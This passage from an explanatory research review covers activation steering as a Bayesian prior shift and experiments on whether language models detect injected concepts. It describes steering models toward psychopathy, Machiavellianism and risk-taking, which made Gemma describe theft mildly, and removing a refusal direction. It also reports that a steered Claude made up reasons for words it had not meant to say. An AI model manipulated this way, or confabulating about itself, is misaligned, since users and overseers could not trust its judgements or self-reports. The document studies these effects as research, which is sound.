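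They therefore let Centaur play three games in which each prompt contained its own earlier choices. In a game like the one above, Centaur adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs not at all, although it had predicted choices better than Llama did. This comparison was with a simulated learner, not with people. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people did and predicted their choices less well than a specialised model did.

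Binz and colleagues had run the horizon task in the same way and reached a more favourable conclusion. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people 52.8, and both explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Different patterns of choice can earn the same reward, so the similar scores don't show that Centaur chooses as people do, but the two papers' findings on exploration do conflict. Until someone resolves this conflict, Centaur is better supported as a predictor of people's next choices than as a replacement for participants.

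Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and could probably learn any data with statistical regularities, human or not. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games (64 per cent correct) much better than an artificial player's (35 per cent), but they had trained it only on human data, so this result doesn't answer the objection. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes the further claim that Centaur is a general model across different areas of psychology.

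Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step, and they give an example of how it could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. An AI reasoning model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, and in those cases people had sided with the best expert against the majority. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The simple model explains the choices, and Centaur helped improve it by revealing a predictable pattern that the earlier version had missed.

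### Are Bayesian models and neural networks rivals?

Griffiths and his colleagues regard Bayesian models and neural networks as complementary, because a neural network can be the mechanism that solves the problem a Bayesian model describes. Ku and colleagues say that even a rough Bayesian description is useful, because its failures show which behaviour needs a mechanistic explanation.

Thomas McCoy and Griffiths demonstrated the idea by distilling a Bayesian prior into a neural network. Neural networks usually need much more text than a child hears, while a Bayesian model with a suitable prior can learn a simple language from a few examples. McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of artificial languages from a prior and trained the network on one after another. After each language, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next from fewer examples. Those weights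 came to work like the prior. The network could then learn new artificial languages from little data, about as well as the Bayesian model, and could also learn from millions of words of English, which would have been impractical for the Bayesian model.

The network in the number game learned to imitate a Bayesian model's answers to one kind of question, while this network acquired a prior it could use for languages it had never seen. This shows that a network can have a Bayesian prior without containing explicit rules or probabilities, but not that ordinary language models or human brains acquire their priors in a similar way.

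Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, is more sceptical of language models as theories of thought. He argues that intelligence begins with an ability to model the world and choose actions, which infants and mice have without language, and that language later extends it. Part of his evidence is that language models perform unevenly. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students but less than 75 per cent on one for eight- and nine-year-olds.

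Models' failures are the weaker part of the case, because models improve quickly and, by Ong's asymmetry, a failure doesn't show that text can't teach something. The amount of data models need is better evidence, at least about how people think. The models in the false-belief study were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still did worse than people.

Tenenbaum would still use language models. In a system he describes, a language model translates sentences into a probabilistic program, which is computer code that represents uncertain facts and how they depend on one another. Bayesian inference on that program then produces the answer. Griffiths also combines the two approaches, but he uses Bayesian models to describe what a network does and to shape what it learns, whereas Tenenbaum would use the network for language and a separate component for reasoning.

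A close match to people's answers can't show which arrangement is closer to the human mind. Shah and colleagues recommend using one as the starting point for experiments on the model. Researchers can change the model's training data, remove some of its components or alter its activations, then check whether the human-like behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

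## Does injecting a representation act like changing a prior?

Within a limited range of strengths, injecting a concept's representation into a language model shifts its average answers as if the concept's prior odds had changed but the evidence in the prompt had not. The model's answers to individual questions shift much less regularly, and some move in the opposite direction.

### How to make and inject a steering vector

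A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer reads the current activations and adds its results to them. To make a steering vector, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as cheerful and gloomy stories, and record the activations at one layer. They average the activations within each set, then subtract one average from the other.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for cheerful stories and (1, 2) for gloomy ones. Subtracting the gloomy average from the cheerful one gives the steering vector, (2, −1). To inject it with strength m, researchers add m times the vector to the activations at that layer while the model processes a new prompt. A strength of 0.5 turns (4, 4) into (5, 3.5), and a negative strength pushes the model toward gloom. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers.

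Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, so researchers often use the same questions in both sets and change only the answers. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, add the resulting vector at every token of the prompt, while Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it only at the last one.

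### Adding an injection to Bayes' rule

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first posted in November 2025, propose that examples in a prompt act as evidence about a hidden concept, while an injection changes the concept's prior. They consider only two possibilities, a concept c (such as a certain personality) and its opposite c′. In log odds, Bayes' rule for a prompt x is a sum:

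log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the starting log odds, b. For the second, Bigelow and colleagues use the sorting task's likelihood, which applies a fixed penalty for each wrong example. Every example in their prompts has the answer that the personality would give, so c is wrong on none of them and c′ is wrong on all N. An ideal learner's log odds would therefore grow linearly with N.

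Language models learn less from each additional example. If the nth example adds A/n^α to the log odds, with α between 0 and 1, then N examples add roughly g N^(1−α), where g = A/(1−α) is the weight of the evidence.

The effect of the injection depends on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a list of activations v is a sum of directions, one for each concept, and each direction counts according to how strongly its concept is present. The directions for different concepts are also nearly perpendicular, so they hardly interfere. If this is true, a weighted sum of the activations, w·v plus a constant, gives the log odds of the concept. Injecting the concept's direction d with strength m changes the weighted sum to

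w·(v + m d) = w·v + m (w·d)

The last term doesn't contain v, so the injection adds the same amount whatever the prompt. With a for w·d, the full formula is

log odds = a m + b + g N^(1−α)

and the probability of the personality's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), the standard logistic function. (The signs in the paper's own formulas are inconsistent, but this version matches its results.) This last step assumes that the model's probability of giving the personality's answer equals its belief in c.

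Here is an invented case with a = 1.5, b = −6, g = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the log odds are 1.5m − 6 + √N:

| Examples in the prompt | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 9 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 36 | 18% | 50% | 95% |
| 81 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

Without an injection, the probability reaches one half at 36 examples, where √36 cancels the −6. An injection of strength 2 adds 3 to the log odds, which lowers the number of examples needed to 9. The same injection raises the probability by about 5 percentage points when there are no examples and by 45 when there are nine or 36, because a given change in log odds has the most effect on a probability near one half. In that range, small changes in a prompt or an injection can therefore change a model's behaviour abruptly, which matters for anyone relying on either to keep a model safe.

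Each further increase in injection strength replaces fewer examples. Raising the strength from 0 to 1 lowers the tipping point from 36 examples to about 20, a drop of about 16, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the tipping point to 9, a drop of about 11. The first increase replaces more examples because it replaces the later ones, which each carry less weight.

### How well does the formula predict?

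Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personality questionnaires, which cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has 1,000 yes-or-no items that ask whether the model would say a given statement, and the answer that fits the personality is "yes" for half of them. Each prompt contained up to 128 items with the fitting answers filled in, followed by a new item. The researchers read the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly and averaged them over 100 random prompts for each combination of prompt length and injection strength.

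They then fitted a, b, g and α separately for each questionnaire, using 25 prompt lengths and 29 strengths. To test the fit, they left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the missing averages from the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. It was 0.97 for the tipping points, which are the numbers of examples at which the personality's answer becomes more probable.

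| Model and task | Correlation for held-out averages |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five questionnaires | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same questionnaires | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same questionnaires | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits it already tends to show | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, relabelled sentiment | 0.96 |

In the relabelled sentiment task, the model judged whether sentences from financial news were positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt had swapped labels. The steering vector was the difference between activations with swapped and ordinary labels. The model needed many more examples to adopt the new labels than it had needed in the questionnaires, but the formula still worked, even with three possible answers.

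These correlations are a weaker test than they seem. Most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, so many smooth formulas that rise with both strength and examples would also have predicted them well. The tipping points are more informative because a formula with the wrong shape would tend to misplace them. But all four constants come from the questionnaire's own data, so the formula can't predict how strongly a new steering vector will act.

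Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a further reason to expect an S-shaped curve. They analyse a simplified language model that has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. In this model, an injection multiplies the weight of each word by a fixed factor, which depends on how much more probable the word is in the texts with the concept than in those without it. Suppose "table" is equally probable in cheerful and other texts, while "happy" is 2.7 times and "ecstatic" 7.4 times as probable in cheerful ones. Injecting cheerfulness then has this effect:

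| Strength | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The combined probability of the two cheerful words keeps rising along an S-curve, but the probability of "happy" rises and then falls as probability shifts to the more extreme word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven real language models and found this rise and fall for individual words, and mostly S-shaped curves for whole concepts such as joy and depression. In some of the exceptions, punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the text degenerated.

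### Where the formula breaks down

In the invented case, an injection strength of 10 should make the personality's answer almost certain even without examples, but in the experiments, very strong injections moved the answers back toward 50 per cent, even after many examples. The formula held for strengths up to about 3 on the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism questionnaires, and up to about 1.5 on the other two.

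Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as an injection gets stronger, the model's output approaches a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. This happens because language models rescale their activations to a standard size before using them, so a huge injected vector leaves almost nothing of the original activations. Someone with an extreme prior would also ignore the evidence, but they would be certain of the concept, whereas the model is undecided. Changing a prior is therefore a poor description of very strong injections.

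Bigelow and colleagues report other failures. Injection typically worked at only one layer or a few, such as layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. It had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, perhaps because that model represents these concepts non-linearly or because the method failed to find the right direction. The researchers also fitted the formula only to averages over many prompts, so a good fit doesn't show that an injection shifts each answer by the predicted amount.

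### A prior or a fixed piece of evidence?

The formula doesn't show that an injection changes the prior. In the invented case, a strength of 2 adds 3 to the log odds. Raising the prior from 0.2 to 5 per cent would do this, but so would another piece of evidence that is 20 times as probable under c as under c′. Bayes' rule adds the log prior odds to the log likelihood ratio, so either change gives the same posterior.

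Bigelow and colleagues call the shift a change in the prior because it should be the same for every input. The plain-language summary of *Belief Dynamics* for the ICML conference describes injection as a nudge to the model's "prior tendency". But some evidence has a constant effect too. A given result from a medical test adds the same amount to every patient's log odds if the test's errors are unrelated to the patient's other symptoms. A constant shift would therefore fit either a change in the prior or added evidence of this kind, and a shift that varied with the input would count against both.

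The formula does rule out an injection working like more examples of the same kind. In the invented case, an injection of strength 2 has the same effect as nine examples when the prompt is otherwise empty. If it worked like nine extra examples, it would add only √45 − √36, or about 0.7, to a prompt that already had 36. According to the formula, it still adds 3. So if the injection is evidence, its effect doesn't shrink as examples accumulate, as the effect of each new example does.

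An injection can sometimes imitate a piece of text more literally. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) study attention, the step in which each token takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. They prove that, for a single attention calculation and under certain conditions, injecting some vector into the activations of one prompt token has exactly the same effect on a later token as adding a word to the prompt. The same vector works for a family of later activations. Outside that family the match is only approximate, and the possible error grows with distance from the family. Longer additions to the prompt are generally harder to imitate.

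An injection can therefore stand in for a fixed piece of evidence, but the match is exact only for some of the activations that read it. The proof also covers one layer at a time, not the whole network, and it constructs a special vector instead of using a difference between averages. Zhu and Zhu also injected existing steering vectors at only the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of injecting them throughout the answer. This result is consistent with an injection acting either as evidence or as a change of prior, since a remark in the prompt and a new prior can each be introduced once and keep influencing the text.

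### Is the shift the same for every input?

Tan and colleagues tested this on 40 datasets, most of them from the collection that later supplied Bigelow and colleagues' questionnaires. For each item, they measured the log odds of the answer that shows the trait at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, then fitted a straight line. The slope corresponds to *a* in the formula, so it should be the same for every item in a dataset.

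The effect of injecting a trait varied widely. In several datasets, it made the matching answer less probable for almost half of the items. The vectors also tended to work less well when Tan and colleagues added an instruction to show or avoid the trait, although a change in the prior should have the same effect under any instruction.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar results with 36 datasets and seven ways of constructing the vector. Every method worked on average, but about a third of all items moved in the wrong direction. The proportion ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

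The wording of the answers may partly explain how such uneven shifts produce smooth averages. Suppose an injection adds 1.5 to the log odds of the trait but also adds 2 to the log odds of saying "yes". Items then shift by 3.5 if "yes" shows the trait and by −0.5 if "no" does. With equal numbers of each, the average shift is 1.5, although no item shifts by that amount. Tan and colleagues found that injections often worked better when the answer matching the trait was a particular word or came in a particular position, even though they had balanced both when making the vectors. These preferences explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others.

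A change in the prior can produce some variation, because some questions reveal the trait better than others. Suppose someone with the trait agrees with a statement 90 per cent of the time and someone without it 60 per cent of the time. Raising the probability of the trait from 5 to 50 per cent then raises the probability of agreement only from 61 to 75 per cent. The log odds of agreement rise by about 0.6, while the log odds of the trait rise by about 3. But a negative shift would require people with the trait to be less likely than people without it to give the answer that supposedly shows it. A few badly written items might work this way, but probably not a third of all the items.

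Braun and colleagues could partly predict which datasets would respond reliably to steering. A steering vector is the average difference in activations between matching and non-matching answers. The more closely the individual differences point in the same direction, the larger the effect and the fewer items move the wrong way. A later master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The constant shift in Bigelow and colleagues' derivation also depends on a straight line being a good approximation.

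These item-by-item results come from older models, mainly Llama 2, and most prompts contained no examples. Bigelow and colleagues also chose questionnaires on which they expected injection to work well, so their formula may describe individual answers better on those than on Tan and colleagues' broader selection. Only item-by-item measurements could show this.

### More than two possibilities

With more than two concepts, an injection can change several beliefs at once. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked after each sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. Injecting a representation of sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Side effects were generally larger for emotions that the model treats as similar to the injected one, with a correlation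 of 0.65 between similarity and effect.

A Bayesian reader who expects sad stories to contain anger would show the same pattern, so the side effects don't rule out a change in the prior. However, they mean that the researcher can't change the prior for one emotion and assume that everything else will stay the same.

Quantities and ordered lists cause a different problem, because a model may represent them along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the days of the week lie in order around a loop. When they moved the activations from one day to another along the loop, the most probable answer passed through the days in between. When they moved them in a straight line, the most probable answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near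 the middle, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more probable than any single day.

A change in the prior could explain the jump, because someone who gradually transfers belief from Monday to Thursday never has to consider Tuesday. The unrelated words are harder to explain this way, because changing the relative probabilities of the seven days shouldn't raise the probability of an answer that isn't a day.

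In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-1B read long lists of random numbers and predict the next one. Each list had an average of 300 or 700 and a standard deviation of 100. If the difference between the two sets of activations represents only the average, injecting half of it should give predictions with an average of 500 and the same spread. The predictions moved toward 500, but their spread grew much larger. Following the curve in the activations, rather than a straight line, kept the spread closer to 100.

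Again, the wider spread may be consistent with Bayes' rule. Someone who thinks that 300 and 700 are equally likely averages would predict numbers with a standard deviation of about 224. But this person is unsure which average is right, whereas the researcher wanted the model to act like someone who believes the average is 500. The researcher can't tell from a strength of one half which of these beliefs the model's responses will reflect after a straight-line injection.

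### Steering risk preferences

The vectors described so far came from contrasting texts, but researchers can also derive them from a model's choices. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, began with the chain-of-choices method that Sanborn and Griffiths had developed for people. They mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, using 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities.

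Next, they recorded the model's activations while it judged how appealing each gamble was. They used regression to find the weighted sum of activations that best predicted the map, and took its weights as the steering vector. For comparison, they made a second vector from the prices the model said it would pay for the gambles, and a third by subtracting activations for words like "safety" from activations for words like "danger".

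Zhu and colleagues tested all three vectors on four choices, such as a guaranteed $3,000 against an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The vector from contrasting words had little effect. Both vectors from the model's own behaviour made it choose the risky option more often when injected with a positive strength and less often with a negative one. Each vector was injected at the layer where it had worked best on these same four choices, so the measured effects are probably somewhat too large.

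The vectors also affected tasks without gambles. When Gemma rated the riskiness of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping or cheating in an exam, the vector from the chain of choices had the largest effect in both directions. This vector worked best at layer 8 for ratings but at layer 39 for choices. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, chose the risky option every time, and none of the vectors noticeably changed this. The log-odds formula offers one explanation, since the probability of the risky choice stays above 99.9 per cent even if the log odds fall from 10 to 8.

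It is unclear which part of a Bayesian model these injections would change. Someone who takes more risks might think bad outcomes are less likely, which is a difference in beliefs, or might mind them less, which is a difference in the loss function. A positive injection of the vector from the chain of choices also led Gemma to write about risky or dishonest acts more mildly, for example describing the theft of a cable connection as a relatively minor offence. This suggests that its judgements changed along with its willingness to gamble, but a person who minds bad outcomes less might use milder words too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask the model for the probability of each bad outcome as well as for a choice, and check whether the injection changes both.

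## What does a language model's report of an injected concept show?

Reports of injected concepts show that some language models can detect a change to their own activations far more often than they raise false alarms. These reports are much weaker evidence that a model can identify the injected concept, because the injection itself makes the concept's name more likely to appear in the answer.

### Lindsey's experiment

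In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the experiment that started this line of work in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half the trials. On each trial, Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

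Lindsey made the steering vector for a word such as "bread" by contrasting a request to talk about bread with requests about other words. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the answer. In one example, the vector came from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

Lindsey sets four criteria for calling such a report introspective:

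1. The description of the internal state is accurate.
2. It depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. The influence is internal. A model that reads its own last few sentences and concludes that it must be obsessed with bread fails this criterion.
4. The model registers the fact about its state before reporting it. A model fails if it begins "I am thinking about" and then adds "love" only because the injection favours that word.

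A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released versions of Claude raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

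Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment tests the fourth criterion only indirectly. The argument is that "yes" doesn't simply put the bread representation into words, so some part of the network must first detect that the representation is out of place.

### How much evidence is a "yes"?

The model's report is a response like any other, so the first comparison is between P(yes | injection) and P(yes | no injection). Suppose these are 20 and 1 per cent, and that injection and no injection are equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an injection after a "yes" is

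0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 0.95

The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is an assumption. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would lower the probability of an injection after a "yes" to 87 per cent. A "no" is far less informative, reducing the probability of an injection only from 50 to 45 per cent. If injections occurred in one conversation in a thousand, the probability of an injection after a "yes" would be only about 2 per cent.

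This calculation gives the same answer whatever caused the model to say "yes". Suppose an injection made a model say "yes" to every question, including whether the Earth is flat. A researcher could still treat "yes" as evidence of an injection, but the model wouldn't be reporting anything about itself. Researchers therefore also have to ask unrelated questions while injecting the concept.

### Does injection make "yes" more likely for any question?

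Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Another version of the prompt allowed the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials, so its reports weren't merely a way to bring up the concept.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, first posted in December 2025, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion using a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They injected concepts into the model while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured the log odds of "yes" over "no" and counted any rise as a detection. By this standard, the model was right 97 per cent of the time for strong injections at the first layer. But the log odds rose by 3.19 for the question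 about injection and by 3.22 for factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises correlated at 0.999.

Researchers can easily miss this kind of shift if they only count answers. Without an injection, Llama's log odds of answering "yes" to the detection question were −3.96, so a rise of 3.19 increases the probability of "yes" from 2 to 32 per cent. If a factual question starts at −12, the same rise leaves the probability of "yes" below 0.02 per cent. Lindsey's control counted answers, so it can't rule out a general shift in Claude's log odds. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which concerns small models, also reports that stronger injections increase the bias toward "yes" without making the model more sensitive to injections.

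Hahami and colleagues then set Llama tasks in which a bias toward "yes" wouldn't help. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model identified the sentence up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It also picked out which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time. Both abilities were strongest for injections in the first few layers and disappeared in later ones. Llama therefore has some access to information about the injection, even though its answers to the yes-or-no question don't show it.

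The most extensive test of larger models is *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026), by the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50, and varied the layer and strength of the injection. Neither model ever reported an injection when there was none.

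Lederman and Mahowald also asked 20 control questions while injecting the ten concepts that each model had detected most often. Among the questions it normally answered "no", Qwen often said "yes" to only one, whether it had a special interest in fruits (23 per cent). Llama's only exception was whether snakes have eyelids (11 per cent). They also estimated the odds of "yes" at each layer, which avoids the weakness of counting answers. On the control questions, injection left these odds at or below their normal level in most layers. On the detection question, it raised them greatly in the middle layers, even in trials where the model went on to say "no".

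The result was less clear when the control question resembled the real one. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half the trials Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind, and asked whether he was doing so. Qwen always answered no when nothing had been injected into Qwen itself, but answered yes in up to 12 to 16 per cent of cases when a concept had been, compared with 30 to 60 per cent when asked about its own injected thoughts. So some of the reports in this format probably come from a bias toward "yes", but a bias of this size would not account for most of them.

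### Does the prompt just look odd?

Injecting "bread" into a model raises the probability it assigns to text about bread, so it may assign an unusually low probability to an ordinary prompt. Suppose a model would normally reply "Ok." to the researcher's introduction with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.01 when "bread" is injected. The "Ok." that the researcher has already written into the conversation is then 80 times less probable than usual, and the model could infer from this that someone has interfered with it. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to working out that you are drunk because the world seems to be spinning, rather than feeling drunk.

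Lederman and Mahowald call this hypothesis "probability matching". But psychologists use that phrase for choosing each option about as often as it is correct or pays off, so "expectation shift" would be a clearer name.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that an injection can change whether a model says it meant to say a word. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as Claude's answer, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that answer, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the answer had no similar effect.

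To test the expectation-shift hypothesis, Lederman and Mahowald showed an injected model a transcript of the same experiment run on a fictional model and asked whether the fictional model had received an injection. The only evidence was the fictional model's reply, "Ok." If the injected model's answer depends only on whether the text looks odd, it should answer "yes" as often about the fictional model as about itself.

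Models often reported that the other model had received an injection when they had received one themselves, but never otherwise. For injections in Qwen's later layers, these reports were almost as common as its reports about itself, and more common at the highest strengths. For earlier layers, reports about itself were much more common, by as much as 51 percentage points at layer 25. In Llama, the largest gap was 15 points.

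Lederman and Mahowald then replaced "Ok." with the name of the concept, such as "Blood." An uninjected Qwen that saw this said 58 per cent of the time that the other model had received an injection. Injecting the concept into Qwen lowered this to as little as 34 per cent, as expected if the injection made the word look less odd. But expectation shift can't easily explain why, when the question was about Qwen itself, the odd word never made an uninjected Qwen report an injection, yet made an injected Qwen more likely to report one.

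They first took the gap between the two kinds of report as evidence that the models have direct access to their internal states. They later became less confident because the prompt about the other model was also longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its reports of early-layer injections fell to about the same level as its reports about the other model. They also wrote a short prompt about another model, which produced many more false reports than the long one, though often fewer than Qwen's reports about itself. The remaining gap is some evidence for direct access, but weaker evidence than the original 51-point gap seemed to be.

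Even if a model doesn't rely on the wording of the prompt, it might be detecting that something is unusual without distinguishing internal causes from external ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compared injections with prompts that told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected many of the injections and raised few false alarms, but they also classified many of the manipulated prompts as injections. When "the text was manipulated" was added as a possible answer, neither model reliably distinguished injections from manipulated prompts; Llama mostly reported an injection, and Gemma mostly reported nothing unusual.

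Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that monitors the first. They point out that a model also uses its activations when it judges whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. The results fit a general mechanism for detecting anything unusual. Such a mechanism can detect a change without identifying its cause, so these failures limit what a "yes" means without showing that the model has detected nothing.

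### Asking after the injection has ended

In Lindsey's experiment the injection was still active while the model answered, so it could affect the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed this influence by injecting a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a fixed conversation, then switching the injection off before asking about it. Language models store some of their calculations for earlier text and reuse them later, so any trace of the concept had to come from those stored calculations.

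With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

This is a rise of about 4.4 in log odds. If injection added that much to every question, the probability of "yes" would rise to 99 per cent on questions where it is normally 50 per cent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked several questions of this kind, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and the probability of "yes" moved by at most 8 percentage points on average. It moved by less than 0.2 points on questions with obvious answers, which is also evidence against a general loss of confidence. However, it moved by up to 26 points on questions that the model often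 gets wrong, and under some prompts it moved more on these than on the question about injection.

The effect also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model distinguished injected from uninjected trials with 68 to 84 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was highest when meaningless filler text replaced the document. The model did about as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75 to 38 per cent with the document that had helped Qwen.

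### What happens inside the network?

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, used 500 concepts to trace how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to changes in different directions. In later layers, a smaller set of "gate" features normally pushes the model to say no, and the evidence carriers suppress these gates. Resetting the most important gates to the values they have without an injection reduced detection from about 40 to 10 per cent.

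In this account, detection involves more than a simple push toward "yes". Resetting the features that most directly promoted "yes" had almost no effect. The researchers also took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between them in each direction. In 23 per cent of the pairs, both injections led to detection. If detection relied on a single "yes" direction, only one of the two would work. But many of the gates respond to text in which someone answers no to a question, so they may not be specific to questions about injection, and control questions are still necessary.

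The ability to detect an injected concept seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this stage, Gemma's answer was "yes" about as often without an injection as with one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared when its developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Post-training may also suppress reports by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, and its rate of detection rose about sixfold. The table shows how informative a "yes" is in their experiments and in those of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, if injection and no injection are equally likely beforehand:

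| Model and condition | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without injection | Probability of injection after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt | 0.3% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B, after post-training | 10.8% | 0.0% | close to 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% |

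Removing the refusal direction makes Gemma report many more injections, but each report is slightly weaker evidence that one occurred. A "yes" from the same Qwen model can be almost uninformative or nearly conclusive, depending on the prompt.

A study from September 2026 avoids yes-or-no answers altogether. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three smaller models a prompt with ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They read the answer from the first token, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue. The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words:

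| Model | Correct word after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10 per cent of the time. Random vectors of the same size led to fewer correct answers than that, so the size of the change can't explain the results. The models also didn't do well when the researchers wrote the concept's name into the list without injecting anything, which suggests they weren't just looking for an odd word. The accuracies for injected concepts are probably higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

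Zou and colleagues found that 32 attention heads in the middle layers mainly controlled whether the model reported a change, while one or two heads in a later layer mainly controlled which word it named. They copied the middle-layer heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the later-layer heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the second word in about 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the first in 3 to 5 per cent.

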